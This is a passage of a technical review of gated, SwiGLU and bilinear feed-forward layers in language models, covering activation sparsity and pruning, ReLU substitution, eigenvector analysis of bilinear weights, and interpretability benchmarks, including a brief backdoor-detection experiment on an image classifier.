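Larger models generally tolerate a higher share of zeros, but they also have more units. Gemma 3 1B keeps about 3,400 units per layer at its critical sparsity, while the 27B model keeps about 5,600. Training also affects the critical sparsity, which is 74% for the 27B model and 84% for its instruction-tuned version. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because they used the same $p$ in every layer and a method tuned to each layer might remove more.

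### Why so many activations are small

*Prox* gives a simple account of why removal does so little damage. *Prox* shows that the activations in a SwiGLU layer roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. If we remove the smallest fraction $p$ of values from such a distribution, the share of the total squared size that remains is

$$q(p) = \frac{1-p}{2}\left(a^2 + 2a + 2\right), \qquad a = -\log(1-p)$$

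Removing the smallest 70% of the values keeps 88% of the squared size, compared with 78% for a normal distribution. Consistent with this, when *Prox* ranked units by the exact product and removed the lowest 70%, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of ten released models. In Ge's model, it rose by 2.5%.

However, a sharp peak isn't evidence that training has produced selective memories, because the product of two numbers tends to be small when either one is. If the gate and input-row dot products were independent and normally distributed with mean zero, their product would have a kurtosis of 9, compared with 6 for a Laplace distribution and 3 for a normal one. A bilinear layer with random weights could therefore have many near-zero activations. To find out how much sparsity comes from training, we would need to prune an untrained layer in the same way and compare how much of its output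 remains.

### Which signal finds the units that matter?

The exact product ranks units best but takes too much computation to calculate first, so practical methods use signals that are faster to compute. CATS ranks units by gate value, and COUNTDOWN ranks them by the input-row dot product. *Prox* estimates the product from compressed 4-bit copies of both sets of rows, ignoring small entries of the input, and then computes the selected units exactly.

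*Prox* compares the three methods at equal savings in computation, which puts the single-branch methods at a disadvantage. They must compute one projection in full, so they have to drop more units to save the same amount. For a 60% saving, they drop 90% of the units while *Prox* drops 70%. At a 40% saving the comparison is nearly even, because they drop 60% and *Prox* drops 62%. These are the scores at that setting, with an average over all ten models:

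| Units chosen by | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No units dropped | 76.1 | 70.1 | 77.9 | 71.6 |
| Gate value | 59.6 | 65.9 | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| Input-row dot product | 73.6 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 68.6 |
| Estimated product | 75.7 | 69.7 | 77.6 | 71.1 |

Choosing which units to keep by the gate works worst in every model, although the difference is small in Gemma 3 12B. Choosing them by an estimated product works almost as well as keeping every unit, even though the estimate is crude. In one layer of Qwen3 8B, about 82% of the units chosen this way matched those chosen by the exact product. The estimate is accurate enough to rank the units but not to replace their activations. At a 70% saving, feeding the estimated values into the output matrix lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 68.6 to 44.3.

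These results count against the idea that the gate selects which memories a released model uses. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) relies on that idea and treats gate values as a natural signal of which units to keep. It tests this in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by keeping only the half of the units with the largest gate values, and concludes that the gate is reliable enough to group units into experts. But gate values can be usable when half the units are removed without being the best signal. In the released models that Yin and Li tested, the input-row dot product was already clearly better than the gate value at 50%, and its lead grew as they removed more units.

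Part of the input row's lead may not depend on the current token, though. A unit with a long input row tends to have a large $|u \cdot x|$ on every token, so ranking by $|u \cdot x|$ may partly pick out units that matter in general. Comparing this ranking with a fixed one, based on each unit's average contribution, would show how much the current token adds.

Training can make the gate the better selector, as it did in Yin and Li's Llama model with 15% of the units kept. In Qwen3.5 4B, after 10 billion tokens of training with the selection in place, choosing by gate value scored 0.9 points higher with 25% of the units kept and 1.3 points higher with 15%. Yin and Li hypothesize that SiLU is suited to selection because it has a lower bound, whereas an input row used for selection must both rank its unit and supply the amount to write. Without such training, both rows of a SwiGLU unit determine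 which memories matter.

### Replacing SiLU with ReLU

In a ReGLU layer the gate does select units, because a closed gate makes a unit's activation exactly zero. Early attempts to make gated models sparse therefore replaced SiLU with ReLU in a trained model and continued training. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie et al., 2024) reports that this raised sparsity in Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67%, and that shifting ReLU's threshold raised it to 71%. The 40% can't refer to exact zeros, since SiLU hardly ever produces them, so the comparison probably mixes two measures of sparsity.

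Song and colleagues noticed that the replacement had left the input-row dot products unchanged, with many still negative. They applied ReLU to both branches, a design they call dReLU:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\, g \cdot x)\,\max(0,\, u \cdot x)$$

If the rows were orthogonal and inputs were equally likely to point in any direction, one ReLU would make 50% of the activations zero and two would make 75% zero. The trained models reached nearly 90% zeros.

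With the second ReLU, a unit's activation is positive when both rows match and zero otherwise. In terms of sign, the unit computes an AND of the two conditions, and it can never subtract its output vector. Negating the input row now changes which inputs activate the unit, so the sign symmetry is gone and both rows have a definite direction. This gated design is the closest to the original key-value reading because its coefficient is never negative, though two keys must match instead of one.

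Song and colleagues found that removing negative activations barely affected perplexity in 300-million-parameter models. After 5 billion training tokens, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SwiGLU. When they kept only the largest 10% of activations, perplexity was 29.19 with dReLU and 112.36 with SwiGLU. In Schug's sgatlin layer, however, a ReLU on the input branch clearly hurt performance. That layer uses only 128 units per token, so it may depend more on each unit's ability to subtract.

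The SwiGLU results are also a check on Ge's. Removing half the units raised the loss by about 0.005 nats, close to Ge's 0.004, but removing 80% raised it by 0.24 nats, more than three times Ge's figure. The models and texts differ, so we can generalise more safely about removing half the units than about removing most of them.

Song and colleagues also converted Mistral 7B to dReLU with 150 billion tokens of further training, after which 90% of activations were zero on average. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 40.2 to 50.8, while its Winogrande score fell from 79.2 to 76.2. The new training data included mathematical text and word problems, so we can't credit the GSM8K improvement to the activation function.

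When a ReLU gate is closed, its gradient is zero, so a unit whose gate is closed on every training input stops learning. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, avoided this by choosing at random between SiLU and ReLU whenever a gate's dot product was negative. For the last 5% of training, they switched to ReLU alone. The table gives their results for a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the random version, they chose SiLU 30% of the time.

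| Activation function in training | Gate values equal to zero | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 0.0002% | 2.122 |
| ReLU throughout | 94.8% | 2.161 |
| Random choice, then ReLU | 88.5% | 2.138 |

The random version removes more than half of the loss that ReLU adds. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it removed about three quarters: the loss was 1.974 with SiLU, 2.043 with ReLU and 1.992 with the random version. Training with SiLU and then switching to ReLU, without the random stage, made 79.9% of the activations zero but gave a less competitive model.

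The 94.8% for ReLU overstates how selective the units are. Lomeli and colleagues found that a large fraction of that model's gate rows had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. The units with these rows are dead and count as zero on every token. If half the units in a layer were dead, 94.8% zeros would mean the working units were active about 10% of the time, not 5%. Dead units disappeared in the models that began with SiLU, so the zeros there come from units that the model can still use.

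A model can have many activations that are exactly zero without performing worse. In Ge's experiments with 152-million-parameter models, replacing SwiGLU with ReGLU raised perplexity from 19.40 to 19.59. Using only squared-ReLU units, which have a single key, no gate and many exact zeros, lowered it to 18.97 with the same number of parameters. These figures are averages over three training runs.

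### Are removable units unused?

In the pruning experiments, the set of removed units can change from token to token. A unit that we can ignore on 99% of tokens may be essential on the rest, so being able to remove a large share of units on each token doesn't mean that we could delete those units from the model.

A unit may have a function even on tokens where removing it barely changes the average loss. Suppose that removing the smaller activations destroys an ability that matters on one token in 1,000, cutting the correct token's probability there to a twentieth of its original value. The loss on those tokens would rise by 3 nats, but the average would rise by only 0.003, slightly less than the increase from removing half the units in Ge's model. Ge compared the gated and mixed designs separately on rare and common tokens, but reports only the average loss for pruning.

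Average accuracy can hide losses in the same way. When Yin and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use 15% of its units instead of 25%, its average on eight common-sense tests fell by only 0.3 points, from 61.5 to 61.2. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, its score fell by 2.4 points, from 40.5 to 38.1. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about 15% of its advantage over guessing. In their 1-billion-parameter model, using 15% of the units lowered the average by 0.8 points compared with the original, but accuracy fell by 5.2 points on HellaSwag and rose by 7.1 on the easy science questions. Further training probably produced the gain and may have hidden some of the harm from removing units.

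Critical sparsity also varies with the task. Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a model with Llama 3 8B's architecture that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. Its critical sparsity was 51% on Winogrande and 83% on PIQA, so many of the units it can lose on PIQA must contribute on Winogrande. Accuracy can also stay high while prediction gets worse. In *Prox*, Gemma 3 12B's score fell only from 77.9 to 77.5 at a 60% saving, despite a large rise in perplexity.

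In two of the models Kong and colleagues studied, the small negative gate values of a few units mattered mainly for grammar. These values could therefore have appeared removable in a pruning study that didn't test grammar.

If a model is trained with a fixed limit on active units, we have better grounds for calling the inactive units unused. Yin and Li found that such a model did worse when they let it use more units than in training. The extra units had never contributed on those tokens during training, so their activations acted as noise. In a released SwiGLU model, every unit contributed to every prediction during training, and later layers may rely on many small contributions together. To call a group of units unused on a kind of text, we would need to remove them together and check both the average change in predictions and the tokens whose predictions change most.

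## What can be read from the weights of a bilinear layer?

Most of the evidence about gated units comes from running a model on text, so it depends on the choice of text. Bilinear layers require less of this evidence because they have no activation function. Their output is a sum of products of input coordinates, which we can rearrange exactly using only the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) built a method on this property in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They credit the idea to a 2023 note in which Lee Sharkey suggested that bilinear layers are easier to interpret because linear operations and a three-way array of numbers can express everything they compute.

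### One matrix for each output direction

Choose a direction $w$ in the residual stream, such as the one that raises the score of a particular token. The amount that a bilinear layer writes along $w$ is

$$w \cdot \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top M_w\, x, \qquad M_w = \sum_i (w \cdot v_i)\, g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. The entry of $M_w$ in row $b$ and column $c$ is the weight on $x_b x_c$. The matrices for all output directions come from one third-order tensor, an array with three indices:

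$$T_{abc} = \sum_i v_{i,a}\, g_{i,b}\, u_{i,c}, \qquad (M_w)_{bc} = \sum_a w_a T_{abc}$$

With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, this tensor would have about 69 billion entries. In practice we compute the matrix for one direction at a time, and each matrix has about 17 million entries.

Since $x_b x_c = x_c x_b$, the output depends only on the sum of the $(b,c)$ and $(c,b)$ entries of $M_w$. We can therefore replace $M_w$ with its symmetric part, $Q_w = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_w + M_w^\top)$. This also makes the gate row $g_i$ and the input row $u_i$ interchangeable, because swapping them only transposes $g_i u_i^\top$.

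A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_j$, which we can take to have length 1. In terms of these, the output is

$$w \cdot \mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (e_j \cdot x)^2$$

The sum has at most one term per dimension of the residual stream, however many hidden units the layer has. The full sum equals the layer's output along $w$ on any input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the matrix is approximately low-rank, and a few terms may be enough to approximate the output.

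### In what sense is an eigenvector a key?

Each eigenvector matches a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue sets how much a match adds to the output, much like a key and its value. In the original reading, we start with a unit's key and then look at what the unit writes, whereas here we first choose an output direction $w$ and then find the input directions that produce it. The eigenvectors depend on $w$, so they aren't a fixed list of the layer's memories.

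Squaring also discards the sign of the match. Inputs along $e_j$ and $-e_j$ have the same effect, and the eigenvalue alone determines whether that effect is positive or negative. If an eigenvector points towards "hot" and away from "cold", its term doesn't distinguish between them. A ReLU key would respond to only one of them.

A constant component in the input can bring the sign back. Suppose $e_j \cdot x$ averages 3 and a feature moves it by 1 in either direction. The square is then 16 or 4, depending on the sign of the feature. The residual stream does have a non-zero average, so a bilinear layer in a transformer can use this. Bias terms have a similar effect, since

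$$(g \cdot x + b)(u \cdot x + c) = (g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) + c\,(g \cdot x) + b\,(u \cdot x) + bc$$

contains two terms that keep the sign. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance, and they found that training often fails to make use of them.

### The product of two coordinates

Take the earlier unit with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$, but without SiLU. Its activation is $x_1 x_2$, and for an output direction with $w \cdot v = 1$ its symmetric matrix is

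$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. One term therefore measures how far the coordinates agree, and the other subtracts how far they differ:

| Input | Term for $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | Term for $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
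| (2, −1) | 0.25 | −2.25 | −2 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.25 | −2.25 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |

Neither term depends on the sign of its match, but together they show whether the coordinates have the same sign. Only the sign of the whole input is lost, so $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ give the same result.

For any unit, the two eigenvalues are $\tfrac{1}{2}(g \cdot u \pm \lVert g \rVert \lVert u \rVert)$. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue lies midway between the rows. A gated unit with a wide-open gate also matches this direction best. If the rows are identical, the negative eigenvalue is zero and the unit has a single key. If they are orthogonal, as they nearly are in most trained gated units, the two eigenvalues are equal in size.

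### Are hidden units a unique set of memories?

The same rearrangement works on the weights of a unit directly:

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big((g+u) \cdot x\big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\big((g-u) \cdot x\big)^2$$

A unit that squares one projection is a bilinear unit with two identical rows. A layer with one unit and a layer with two can compute the same function, although on the key-value reading they contain different numbers of memories. *CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest number of units that can produce a given matrix $Q$. If $Q$ has $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative eigenvalues, squared projections need $n_+ + n_-$ units, while units with two different rows need only the larger of $n_+$ and $n_-$. For example, a matrix with three positive and two negative eigenvalues needs five units of the first kind or three of the second.

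Fixing the number of units doesn't always settle which ones they are. Suppose one unit adds $x_1^2\, v_1$ to the residual stream and another adds $x_2^2\, v_2$. The same total is

$$x_1^2\,(v_1 + v_2) \;-\; (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)\, v_2$$

which is also the output of two units. If the first coordinate represented ships and the second represented weather, the original layer would have one memory for each, and the second layer would have a unit that responds to both.

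A known theorem about tensors looks as if it should rule this out. According to Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a tensor made from $R$ units has only one such decomposition, apart from order and scale, if

$$k_g + k_u + k_v \ge 2R + 2$$

Here $k_g$ is the largest number such that any $k_g$ of the gate rows are linearly independent, and $k_u$ and $k_v$ are defined the same way for the input rows and output vectors. The ships-and-weather layer meets the condition, since $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. But the theorem applies to the tensor before we make it symmetric, and the function determines only the symmetric part. The condition also can't hold in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and the usual width of about 10,900 units, because the left side is at most 12,288, which allows no more than 6,143 units.

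Typical units probably allow less freedom than the two in this example. If two units have four linearly independent rows between them and different output vectors, no other pair of units can replace them, because any mixture of their two matrices has rank 4 and a single unit supplies at most rank 2. Units with aligned rows, like the two in the example, are the ones we can replace without increasing the number of units. But we can always split a unit into two squares, so we can never conclude from the function alone that the hidden units in the file are the memories.

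### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors on a problem with a known answer. A public interpretability challenge had asked people to work out how a small classifier labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The correct label was "true" if the image closely resembled one particular "1", or that image with light and dark reversed. The team trained a bilinear model on the same task. For the output direction that separates "true" from "false", the model had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target digit.

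This confirms that the method can recover a known mechanism from weights, but the task suits it unusually well because the target and its reversed copy should get the same answer, and a squared match is equal for both. Biases also helped the model by letting it learn a threshold.

For ordinary digit recognition, the output directions are the ten classes. The two largest positive eigenvectors for "5" match its top stroke at different heights, and the next two match its lower part. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports that keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the eigenvectors pick out edges such as the gap between trouser legs. The largest eigenvector for each digit was also similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

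Even so, an eigenvector can mislead if we read it alone. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the first eigenvector for "1" were all of the digit "4". The largest negative eigenvector for "1" matched horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancelled this error.

Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training data, made a large difference to how readable the eigenvectors were. Without it, they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost never lit. Adding random noise to each layer's input during training removed these weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the eigenvectors smoother but reduced accuracy, and using both methods gave about the same accuracy as no regularisation. So equally accurate models can differ greatly in how readable their weights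 are.

The low rank also depends partly on training. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors, and most of the image models used strong weight decay. The evidence on noise conflicts, because the main text of the later paper reports that rank falls as noise increases, but the measurements in its appendix show that the number of important eigenvectors rises.

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors matter causally by using them to build patterns that make the model misread an image. Adding an eigenvector for "3" to an image could also activate eigenvectors for other digits, because the eigenvectors of different output directions overlap. They therefore solved for a pattern that matches one chosen eigenvector and has a dot product of zero with the others in the set. These patterns don't look like digits, but they lowered accuracy much more than shuffled versions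 did. Pearce and colleagues compare them to keys, since each activates one entry more selectively than the eigenvector does.

### From single words to features

In a one-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, the output directions can be tokens. The earlier paper studied what raises the score of "swim" relative to other verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as the subject of a sentence. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue responded to both the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes, probably because "swim" can begin "swimsuit".

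An eigenvector with a large negative eigenvalue lowered the score of "swim" in texts full of words related to swimming, and other output tokens had similar eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues suggest that these eigenvectors remove predictions that attention has already added, as the weakening units of gated models may do.

In a deeper model, most layers don't write directly to the vocabulary, so token directions are less useful. Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders instead. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, they examined a feature that activates on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". In its matrix, negation and negative sentiment interacted strongly with each other but not much with themselves. The two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. This is almost the pattern of $x_1 x_2$: either input alone activates both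 eigenvectors about equally and their contributions cancel, while the two together activate the positive one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

They also checked a broader set of features, including some from two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and with two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs that activated the feature, and correlations on other inputs were generally lower.

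The result also depends on how long the autoencoder was trained. In a separate test on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank therefore depends on both the layer and the chosen output directions. Those directions come from data, so the analysis of a deep language model no longer uses weights alone.

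The analysis is also hard to extend to many layers. We can treat each eigenvector in one layer as an output direction for the previous layer and repeat the procedure, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. Attention complicates this too, so for language models the exact analysis has mostly covered one feed-forward layer at a time.

### The cost of leaving out the activation function

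Shazeer's bilinear model did slightly worse than SwiGLU, and later comparisons agree. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the children's stories and recorded their loss:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but the bilinear layer ran faster, so SwiGLU had almost no advantage at equal training time. Faster code for the gated layers could restore that advantage.

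Riggs (2026) ran a larger test in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, training models with 500 million parameters and also replacing the softmax in attention with products. The modified model needed about 4% more data to match the unmodified model's loss, and Riggs puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. The difference appears small at these sizes, but leading models are far larger.

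### Comparing functions instead of units

If different units can compute the same function, comparing two networks weight by weight can give the wrong answer. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the symmetrised tensors instead. For two bilinear layers with one output, no biases and symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the measure starts from the average product of their outputs on standard Gaussian inputs:

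$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top A x)(x^\top B x)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$$

Dividing by the corresponding size of each layer gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so the one-unit and two-unit versions of $x_1 x_2$ count as identical. The right-hand side contains only weights. The team extended the calculation to several layers without building the very large tensor for the whole network.

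They tested the measure by planting a backdoor in a one-layer model that reads house numbers. During further training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label "9". The model learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, and it still classified 81% of clean test images correctly. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the model from before and after this training. Higher numbers mean a clearer separation.

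| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and located it in the right class. Testing the outputs with the diamond worked better, but that requires knowing the trigger already. Tensor similarity also needs a clean version of the same model for comparison, and it identifies the affected output more clearly than the responsible components.

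The largest test covered 101 checkpoints of a two-layer attention model trained on general text. The measure showed distinct stages of training that comparisons of outputs did not clearly separate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not apply to most current architectures, including any with SwiGLU.

### Quadratic features of a gated model

Bilinear autoencoders apply the same algebra to an ordinary model's internal vectors. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each feature is a product of two projections, whereas features in a standard sparse autoencoder lie along single directions. The network learns to reconstruct all the pairwise products of the vector's coordinates. Several features together can describe a curved shape, and one combination arranged the first digits of years in a circle.

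*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Features that combined several squared projections reconstructed the vectors better than single squares did, and five dimensions captured most of these combined features well. One combined feature had opposite signs on "for" in "for example" and on "for" elsewhere.

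The features were also ambiguous in the same way as hidden units. When autoencoders differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, their individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar settings. We can therefore trust the space more than any particular feature in it. The study includes no interventions on Qwen, so it doesn't show that the model uses these features. It also describes vectors the model produces, not the weights of its feed-forward layers.

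### Can training keep memories separate?

Ambiguity about units would matter less if training tended to give each one a separate job. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that multiplication encourages this. They consider a matrix $Q$ that training pulls towards a target made of independent components with strengths $s_i$. If $Q$ already has the same singular vectors as the target, the learned strength $c_i$ of each component follows its own equation:

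$$\dot{c}_i = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how much of that component the two sets of rows contain. No equation involves another component, so setting one target to zero would remove that component and leave the rest alone. But the assumption that the singular vectors already match does most of the work, and the derivation also needs a squared loss and very small training steps.

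Nema and colleagues trained networks to compute a sum of two products, $x_1^\top A x_2 + x_2^\top B x_3$, that share the input $x_2$. Individual units in the bilinear network specialised in one product or the other. Deleting units removed nearly all of the first product while keeping over 90% of the accuracy on the second. In a ReLU network, most units contributed to both products, and accuracy on both fell together as units were deleted.

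The target in this experiment has the same form as a bilinear layer, which gives the bilinear network an advantage. The other tasks were also small and algebraic, such as arithmetic with remainders and steps around a cycle of 400 points. SwiGLU and GEGLU networks behaved much like bilinear ones on several of these tasks, which suggests that the benefit comes from multiplying two projections, whether or not one passes through an activation function.

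### How much of a SwiGLU unit is bilinear?

SiLU splits exactly into a linear part and a remainder:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{2} + \frac{t}{2}\tanh\frac{t}{2}$$

A SwiGLU unit's activation is the sum of an exactly bilinear part, $\tfrac{1}{2}(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, and a remainder equal to the bilinear part times $\tanh(g \cdot x/2)$.

| Gate dot product | Bilinear part of the gate value | Remainder | Gate value |
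|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2.00 | 1.93 | −0.07 |
| −1 | −0.50 | 0.23 | −0.27 |
| −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 3.93 |

The remainder is less than a tenth of the bilinear part only when the gate dot product is between about −0.2 and 0.2. When the gate is wide open, the remainder roughly equals the bilinear part, so a unit whose gate is always wide open is again nearly bilinear, with twice the weight. When the gate is firmly closed, the remainder cancels the bilinear part.

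Negating the input leaves the bilinear part unchanged and changes the sign of the remainder. Averaging a SwiGLU layer's outputs on $x$ and $-x$ therefore leaves a purely bilinear function, and the eigenvectors of its matrices describe that average exactly. Only the remainder depends on the sign of the whole input. It also depends differently on the gate row and the input row, which makes the two rows distinguishable and prevents us from splitting a unit into two squares.

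The remainder's average size depends on the distribution of gate dot products. Suppose the two dot products are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the input-row dot product has a mean of zero. If the gate dot product also has a mean of zero, the bilinear part supplies about 70% of the activation's average squared size. If the gate dot product has a mean of −1, the gate is closed on 84% of inputs, and the remainder's average squared size is more than three times the activation's. The bilinear part alone is useless in that case, because the two parts mostly cancel. This second case may be closer to real layers, since most gates were closed on a typical token in the models Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied.

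A fitted approximation does better than a fixed half. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best quadratic approximation to ordinary and gated layers with Gaussian inputs. For one gated unit with independent dot products, this amounts to replacing the gate value with a straight line, $\alpha + \beta\,(g \cdot x)$, where $\beta$ is the average slope of the activation function. In the two cases above, the best line would capture about 82% and 54% of the activation's average squared size.

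Belrose and Rigg found that quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in a trained network's outputs. That network was a single ReLU layer for MNIST, with no gates, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians also required too much computation for that network, and they finished the quadratic fit by ordinary training.

ReGLU permits a more limited exact analysis. Arefin and colleagues point out that once we fix which gates are open, the open units form a bilinear layer and the closed ones contribute nothing. We could therefore compute eigenvectors for a particular token, but they would apply only to inputs that leave every gate in the same state. In a layer with thousands of units, even a small change to the input may open or close some gates.

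### Converting a trained model

Another option is to train the activation function away. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, using the function $t\,\sigma(\beta t)$. With $\beta = 1$ this is SiLU, and with $\beta = 0$ it is $t/2$, which is exactly the bilinear part of the split. In the earlier paper, they either set $\beta$ to zero at once or lowered it gradually during further training, and both methods reached the same loss. The validation losses on web text were:

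| Model | Further training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original SwiGLU | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear version did better than the original only because the original had learned from a different mix of text. In a fair comparison, with the SwiGLU model given the same extra training, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher, which makes its perplexity about 17% higher. With more training, the difference fell to 0.06, though the SwiGLU model had already stopped improving by 105 million tokens. A later run with a different schedule ended about 0.05 above its SwiGLU baseline after 400 million tokens. These amounts of training are small compared with the 3 trillion tokens used to train the original.

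A trained SwiGLU model can therefore be made bilinear with a modest penalty, at least at this size. The extra training may have moved the model's computations elsewhere, so the original wasn't necessarily nearly bilinear. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it. To learn about the original, we could set $\beta$ to zero in one layer at a time and measure the loss before any further training. The eigenvectors of layers where the loss barely rises would describe what the original model computes.

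## Which findings from ReLU and GELU models hold in gated models?

We can't analyse a released SwiGLU layer exactly from its weights, so research on gated models still relies heavily on ideas from ReLU and GELU models. Four matter most for the key-value reading: units respond to input patterns that people can interpret, output vectors promote related tokens, recognisable types of unit recur, and a small set of units can account for a behaviour. All four have some support in gated models, though most need qualification. Few experiments change only the gate.

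### Readable input patterns

Geva and colleagues found at least one pattern for every key they sampled in a ReLU model. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* is the broadest test on gated models. It compares hidden units with the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train because they expect single units to mix several concepts. The comparison therefore shows how much interpretability the extra training adds.

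The team defined a gated unit's feature activation as the whole product, $\varphi(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, and used the unit's output vector as the feature's direction. They tested three gated models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two ungated ones (GPT-2 and Pythia 70M). Since autoencoder features are sparse, they also tried keeping only the ten largest unit activations for each token. They used a layer with random weights as a baseline.

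They scored the features with SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests. These five measures show the main differences:

- Description accuracy: GPT-4o describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to label 14 other texts as active or inactive.
- Concept detection: a simple classifier sees only a few features and tries to recognise a property such as sentiment.
- Absorption: this measures how far a simple concept, such as words beginning with "S", is spread over several features. Lower is better.
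- Cue removal: a classifier has learned a misleading cue, such as gender in a test about professions. The score is the share of lost accuracy that returns after removing the 20 features most closely tied to the cue.
- Variance explained: this measures how much of the layer's output the features reproduce.

The table gives the results for a middle layer of two gated models.

| Measure | Model | Autoencoder | All units | Ten largest units | Random layer |
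|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Concept detection | Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Absorption | Gemma 2 2B | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Cue removal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
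| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Variance explained | Gemma 2 2B | 0.699 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 1 | 0.238 | 1 |

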